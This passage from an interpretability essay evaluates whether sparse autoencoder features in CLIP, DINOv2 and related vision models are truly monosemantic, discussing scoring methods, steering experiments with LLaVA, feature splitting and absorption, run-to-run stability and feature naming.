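For the final layer of DINOv2, tested on photographs of birds, the average scores were:

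| Units | Average prediction score |
|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.28 |
| Features of a basic ReLU SAE | 0.35 |
| Features of an SAE that selects features one at a time | 0.35 |
| Features of a TopK SAE | 0.16 |

Two of the three SAEs did slightly better than the original coordinates, but the TopK SAE did worse, so an SAE does not automatically improve on the units it starts from. The advantage was also much smaller than the one measured by MS. Neither the basic SAE nor the TopK SAE was very sparse, with half of the basic SAE's features and a fifth of the TopK SAE's active on a typical patch. The equal-width SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained on CLIP's final output used about 2.6% of their features per image, and might do better.

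In the same experiment, the original coordinates scored higher on MS than the features of the basic SAE, 0.060 to 0.050. However, Chiaburu and colleagues used the uncorrected formula, which divides by the number of pairs. Under that formula, the unit in the koala example that responds only to koalas scores 0.00008, while the less selective unit scores 0.0026, about 32 times as high.

Their other results show the same pattern. They tested three types of SAE on three encoders and three sets of images. In all nine combinations of encoder and image set, the SAE with the most active features had the highest MS and the one with the fewest had the lowest. We would expect this if the score mainly reflected how often features are active.

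They also found no strong correlation between MS and the prediction score, and concluded that no single measure is enough to verify that SAE features are interpretable. That may be right, but their MS results are weak evidence for it, because a corrected score might have ranked the SAEs differently.

Human judgement only modestly supports the prediction score. Sixteen people did the same task for two SAE features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, the correlation between their scores and Gemma's was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

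### Changing a feature's activation

Researchers can also change an SAE feature's activation and observe how a model's output changes. LLaVA uses CLIP's vision encoder to process images, so Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between that encoder and LLaVA's language model. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised the activation of a feature for pencils, the poem first mentioned the qualities of pencils and then became a poem about pencils.

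They repeated this kind of test with 100 features and compared the results with difference-in-means, a method that finds a direction by subtracting the average activations for one set of examples from those for another. GPT-4.1-mini judged the outputs:

| Outcome | SAE features | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| The added concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| The model still followed the request | 85.8% | 66.2% |
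| The suppressed concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| The model still described unrelated images correctly | 81.4% | 38.7% |

The SAE features were no better at adding or removing the intended concept, but they interfered much less with everything else, as we would hope if each feature had one meaning. This test comes closer than a similarity score to the causal test that Barez and colleagues require, because it checks for effects on other concepts.

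The effects were sometimes less specific than the images. Raising a feature for golden retrievers could make the language model mention any kind of dog. Pach and colleagues suggest that the language model may not distinguish such fine categories, in which case the feature could still be monosemantic within CLIP. Some features had no clear effect.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) made CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks by suppressing selected SAE features. Interventions worked best in the middle layers. The improved resistance suggests that SAE features can separate some of the effect of writing from the effect of the object itself, which would be useful even if the two are facets of one concept. But suppressing a group of features could block an attack even if some of them had more than one meaning.

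Comparing SAE features with difference-in-means is a demanding test, but it doesn't show whether the features are better units than neurons. To show that, researchers would need to apply the same intervention to SAE features and neurons. For example, they could raise the activation of an MLP neuron that responds to pencils until it added the concept to answers as often as the SAE feature did, then compare how much each disrupted the rest of the answer.

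### The missing comparison with neurons

Nobody appears to have published monosemanticity scores for CLIP's MLP neurons or for the channels in the last layer of its ResNets. The scores could be much higher than 0.01. A ResNet channel is never negative after its ReLU, so an image that doesn't activate it would have no weight in the score. A GELU can produce negative values, but none below about −0.17. If an MLP neuron's highest activation were 5, zero would become 0.03 after rescaling, compared with 0.5 for a coordinate that ranges evenly on both sides of zero.

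A fair comparison would use an SAE trained on the same layer as the neurons. Researchers could set each neuron's weaker activations to zero until it was active on the same share of images as a typical SAE feature, then score both. Doing the same with random directions would show how much of the score comes from ignoring weak activations. The images should include drawings and written names, and people should judge whether the different kinds of image belong together, since a model such as DINOv2 can't be relied on to do so.

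If the neurons scored almost as high as the SAE features, much of the advantage that Pach and colleagues found would come from sparsity and from their choice of original units. There would be strong evidence that neurons are the wrong units if they scored only slightly higher than random directions while the features scored much higher. The first result seems more likely for the last convolutional layer, where Goh and colleagues found neurons easier to interpret than random directions. For the MLP neurons in CLIP's vision transformers, the result is much harder to guess from the existing evidence.

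## Whether sparse features are themselves single concepts

SAE features can serve as the standard for judging CLIP's neurons only if each feature has a single meaning. SAE training can produce features that look monosemantic but cover only an odd part of a concept.

### Splitting and absorption

Suppose an SAE is too small to have a feature for every breed of dog. It might have one feature for dogs in general, whose direction is roughly what the vectors for pictures of dogs have in common. The vector for a picture of a beagle differs a little from this, and the SAE's reconstruction leaves the difference out. A wider SAE trained on the same vectors has room for separate beagle, poodle and husky features, each of which reconstructs its own breed more accurately. This is called feature splitting, and the general dog feature may disappear when it happens.

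Splitting doesn't make features polysemantic, because "beagle" is as much a single concept as "dog". But the number of concepts in a layer then depends on the width of the SAE. If we counted a neuron's meanings by the number of SAE features active on the same images, a neuron for dogs might have one meaning with a narrow SAE and dozens with a wide one.

Pach and colleagues argue that their features capture distinct concepts because the features' top images rarely overlap. They compared the 16 most activating ImageNet images for each of about 12,000 features, and only 16,000 of 75 million pairs of features had any image in common. But that is about 0.02% of pairs, as we would expect if each feature's images had been picked at random from the 1.28 million in the dataset. The result does show that few features are near-duplicates, since only 20 pairs shared more than half of their combined images.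 A single concept could still be split between features, because two features that divided the beagle pictures between them would have no images in common.

Absorption is harder to notice. Let d be a direction that all dogs share and b a perpendicular direction that only beagles have, so that a beagle's vector is d + b. An SAE with one feature for d and another for b needs both to reconstruct a beagle. If the second feature points along d + b instead, it can reconstruct the beagle alone, and the dog feature can stay inactive. Training favours this solution because it uses fewer active features. The "dog" feature then responds to every breed except beagles.

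A feature that activates only on dogs other than beagles would look monosemantic to a person and could get a high monosemanticity score, because all the images that activate it show dogs. But its recall for dogs is flawed because it misses beagles, as a Trump neuron's recall is flawed if it misses most pictures of Trump. Elhage and colleagues define a feature as a concept that a larger network would give its own neuron, and "dogs other than beagles" is unlikely to meet that definition.

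Researchers first described both effects in language models, and it is unclear how common absorption is in CLIP's SAEs. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, so one could look for absorption by measuring how often a dog feature is active on each breed. Matryoshka SAEs should show less absorption, because their first group of features has to reconstruct beagles without the narrower features in later groups.

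### Different runs, different features

Everyone who downloads RN50x4 gets the same Spider-Man neuron, but two SAE training runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries of features, because training starts from random numbers. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar two such dictionaries are. It paired their features so that the total similarity was as high as possible, then averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, so identical dictionaries would score 1.

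On DINOv2, TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed scored 0.54, and basic ReLU SAEs scored 0.71. Changing 5% or 10% of the training data had a similar effect. Fel and colleagues take a score of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the features recur and the rest are new. But the average would be the same if every feature had a mediocre match. In one of their examples, the second most important feature for rabbits in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to its counterpart in another run.

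The features that an SAE uses most are much more consistent between training runs than its features overall. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on SigLIP 2 and found an average similarity of only 0.16 between runs. But 512 of the features accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and the similarity for the 512 most used was 0.92. If those features match equally well in the full comparison, the remaining 3,584 have an average similarity of only about 0.05, so their directions are practically unrelated between runs.

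The unstable features are often the specific ones. According to Papadimitriou and colleagues, heavily used features tend to represent things like "red" or "two women", while rarely used ones include "yaks" and "valentines day hearts". A Spider-Man feature would probably be rarely used, so it could be clear in one dictionary and have no counterpart in another. That would make it a poor standard for judging the Spider-Man neuron.

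Fel and colleagues reduced this instability with an "archetypal" SAE, in which each feature's direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors or of their cluster centres. A relaxed version, which allows small departures from this rule, scored 0.93 for stability on DINOv2 and explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for the TopK SAE.

A stable feature could still mix concepts, so they also tested SAEs on images with known contents. They made twelve sets of collages. Each collage showed four objects from a collection of 9 to 20, such as different gems. They ran the collages through a vision model and trained an SAE with as many features as there were objects in the collection. For each object, they then found the feature and threshold that best predicted whether the object was present.

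With SigLIP as the vision model, the predictions were right 82.9% of the time for TopK SAEs and 96.0% for archetypal SAEs. Always answering "absent" would be right about 71% of the time, assuming there was one set of each size from 9 to 20. TopK SAEs, the most common kind, therefore fell well short of isolating single objects, even though they had the right number of features and the archetypal result shows that the information was available. SAEs with thousands of features may behave differently, but this is one of the few tests in which the right answer is known.

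### What the label "dog" leaves out

A stable feature with a sensible label can still respond to something narrower than its label suggests. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a feature labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or mainly to its fur. If it responds mainly to fur, we would expect it to respond to bears and fur coats too, but top images containing only dogs wouldn't reveal this.

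They call the area over which a feature gathers evidence its information scope. They measure it indirectly with a Contextual Dependency Score, which is based on how much the feature's activity changes when its surroundings change slightly.

For each feature, they take the five images that activate it most. They resize each image to be one patch wider and taller than the encoder's grid, then take two crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The crops overlap almost completely. The shared patches contain identical pixels, but their positions in the grid differ by one row and one column, and each crop has a different strip of image around the edge.

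For each crop, they then map where the feature is active within the overlap and scale the map so that its values sum to 1. The earth mover's distance between the two maps is the least total movement of activity needed to turn one into the other. The score is this distance divided by the length of the overlap's diagonal, averaged over the five images.

For example, CLIP's ViT-B/16 divides an image into 14 × 14 patches, so the overlap is 13 × 13 and its diagonal is 18.4 patches long. If a feature stays active on the same patch of a dog's ear in both crops, that image contributes 0. If all the activity moves three patches across and four down, a distance of five patches, the image contributes 5 / 18.4, or 0.27.

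Most features in three CLIP encoders had low scores, with a separate group of high ones:

| CLIP encoder | SAE features | Low score (local) | High score (global) | Share with high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 24,576 | 17,329 | 7,247 | 29% |
| ViT-L/14 | 32,768 | 27,887 | 4,881 | 15% |
| ViT-L/14 with larger images | 32,768 | 22,323 | 10,445 | 32% |

Ro and colleagues chose a different cutoff for each encoder, between 0.13 and 0.20, so the shares aren't strictly comparable.

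The high-scoring features are active mainly on outlier patches. These are a few patches, often in plain background areas, whose vectors are unusually long and seem to carry information about the whole image. Someone who saw where such a feature was active might conclude that it detects sky or blank walls, when it may represent something about the entire scene.

Ro and colleagues also removed each group of features and trained simple classifiers on what was left. Removing the local features from ViT-B/16 lowered its score for labelling image regions from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the global ones barely changed it (26.0). Results for ImageNet classification were less consistent. Removing the local features reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9%, but removing either group improved accuracy for ViT-L/14 with larger images.

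The two groups evidently have different roles, which semantic labels don't capture. But a high score doesn't mean that a feature is polysemantic. In the published examples, the images that activate high-scoring features are often less alike, though some are still clearly related. A feature for beach scenes could also have one meaning even if it were active in different parts of the background.

A low score also doesn't show whether a "dog" feature responds to the animal or to its fur. A feature might activate only when most of a dog is visible, but always on the head. Its activity would stay on the head in both crops, so its score would be low even though it depends on a large area. Telling these possibilities apart would require changing the picture, for example by showing a dog's outline without fur or fur without a dog.

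### Separate features for images and captions

Papadimitriou and colleagues investigated whether SAE features connect different kinds of input, as multimodal neurons do, by training SAEs on image vectors and caption vectors together. They used COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and tested CLIP and three other models. For each feature, they calculated

modality score = image average / (image average + caption average)

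where the averages are the feature's mean activation on images and on captions. A feature that responds equally to both scores 0.5, and one that responds only to images scores 1.

In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1. Some scored near 0.5, but almost all of the most heavily used features responded to only images or only captions. The study shows this in histograms and gives no exact percentages.

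A feature can respond only to images or only to captions without its direction representing "image" or "caption". Papadimitriou and colleagues tried using each direction to tell image vectors from caption vectors, and many, especially in CLIP, did little better than chance. They attribute the one-sided responses to the limit on how many features can be active at once. Suppose that, before the limit applies, photographs of bananas give a feature an activation of 0.5 and captions about bananas give it 0.3. If the limit puts the cutoff at 0.4, the feature will respond only to the photographs, even though its direction is relevant to both.

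To match image features with caption features, they scored each pair by multiplying how strongly the two features are active together on matching images and captions by the cosine similarity of their directions. In CLIP, this linked a caption feature for "banana" to several image features, including ones for bananas on a table, bananas in someone's hand and cut bananas. Each of these image features could count as monosemantic, but the SAE has divided what we would normally call one concept among several features.

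However, the captions in this experiment went through CLIP's text encoder, whereas the multimodal neurons that Goh and colleagues found respond to words that appear in images. So a feature that responds only to images could still respond to both a photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider". COCO is a poor dataset for checking this because it has few drawings and few images of isolated words.

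Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained SAEs on seven mixtures of images and captions, from five times as many images as captions to the reverse. Increasing the share of either type produced more features for that type, although the most heavily used features changed little. An SAE trained on ordinary photographs might therefore have no feature that covers a superhero's costume, comic-book drawings and written name. If it had a clean feature for photographs of spiders, that wouldn't show that the broader Spider-Man neuron mixes concepts.

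### How many features have names

CLIP's text vectors can be used to suggest names for SAE features because they occupy the same space as its image vectors. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the output of CLIP's ResNet-50, compared each feature's direction with the text vectors of 20,000 common English words, and named the feature after the word with the highest cosine similarity. Unlike CLIP-Dissect, this method doesn't use the images that activate the feature.

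The best matches between features and their names are convincing. The top images for "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "fog" fit those names in four different datasets, and the images for "asleep" showed several species. But Rao and colleagues picked these examples from features whose directions were close to their names. Every feature has a nearest word that can serve as its name, so a name alone doesn't show that a feature is interpretable.

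Rao and colleagues asked people to judge features with high, intermediate and low similarity to their names. Participants rated whether each feature's top images shared a recognisable concept and, if so, whether the name was accurate. Features with lower similarity to their names had less consistent images. The researchers conclude that people may not be able to interpret some features at all.

The participants also judged entries of CLIP's own image vector, which were named using CLIP-Dissect, and found the SAE features significantly more interpretable. Pach and colleagues didn't report a direct human comparison like this with original units, but the units compared here weren't neurons in the stricter sense either.

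A stricter approach is to accept only names that pass some check. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) also matched feature directions with words in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, and reported more than 120 concepts they could verify in both images and text. Their dictionaries had between 4,096 and 24,576 features, so 120 would be about 3% of the smallest and 0.5% of the largest.

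The other 97% or more may still be meaningful. Fel and colleagues, for example, found a feature in DINOv2 for the edges of petals, which is easy to understand from pictures but has no common one-word name. Other features might fail because the vocabulary lacks the right word or because the check is too strict. Still, Zaigrajew and colleagues verified concepts for only a small part of each dictionary, and it is unknown how many features cannot be named.

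### Changing what LLaVA describes

Names and top images show what a feature is associated with. To test what it does, researchers can steer it by changing its activation. Besides the LLaVA experiments described earlier, Pach and colleagues ran a simpler one in which the model had to describe an image in exactly one word.

The researchers set one feature's activation to 100 at every position in a plain white image, recorded the answer, and repeated this for 1,000 features. They then used CLIP to measure how similar each answer was to the 16 images that most activated the feature. For reference, ImageNet pictures had an average similarity of 0.283 to the correct class name and 0.185 to a random one.

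| Input image | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| Random ImageNet images | 0.211 | 0.263 |

The second row comes from a version with 1,000 ordinary images and ten features. Pach and colleagues describe the improvement as about 22%, relative to the starting value of 0.212. As a share of the difference between the random and correct pairings, the gain on the white image is about 48%.

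The features therefore affect the output, usually in the direction their top images suggest. The result is also some evidence that each feature's top images share a concept. Suppose a feature's top images were half pencils and half something unrelated. The answer "pencil" would have an average similarity of about 0.234 to them (0.283 to the pencils and 0.185 to the rest). The actual average of 0.259 would be hard to reach if most features were even mixtures like this.

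A one-word answer can't directly reveal a second meaning. If a feature represented both pencils and rulers, LLaVA could name only one. An average over 1,000 features can hide many that are polysemantic or have no effect. The test is also partly circular, because the features and the similarity scores both come from CLIP.

A more basic limitation is that steering tests only what a feature adds to the vector, not what activates it. A feature that responded strongly to pencils and weakly to chopsticks might always make LLaVA say "pencil". Judged by steering and by its top 16 images, the feature would seem to represent a single concept, even though it responds to two things.

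Suppressing a feature shows whether other features in the dictionary also represent its concept. When Pach and colleagues set a laptop feature to increasingly negative values, LLaVA first described the laptop in the picture as a computer monitor, and only later stopped mentioning it. When they suppressed a knife feature, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils. Other features probably still indicated a screen or a kitchen tool, so even if the laptop feature has only one meaning, it isn't the only place where CLIP represents laptops.
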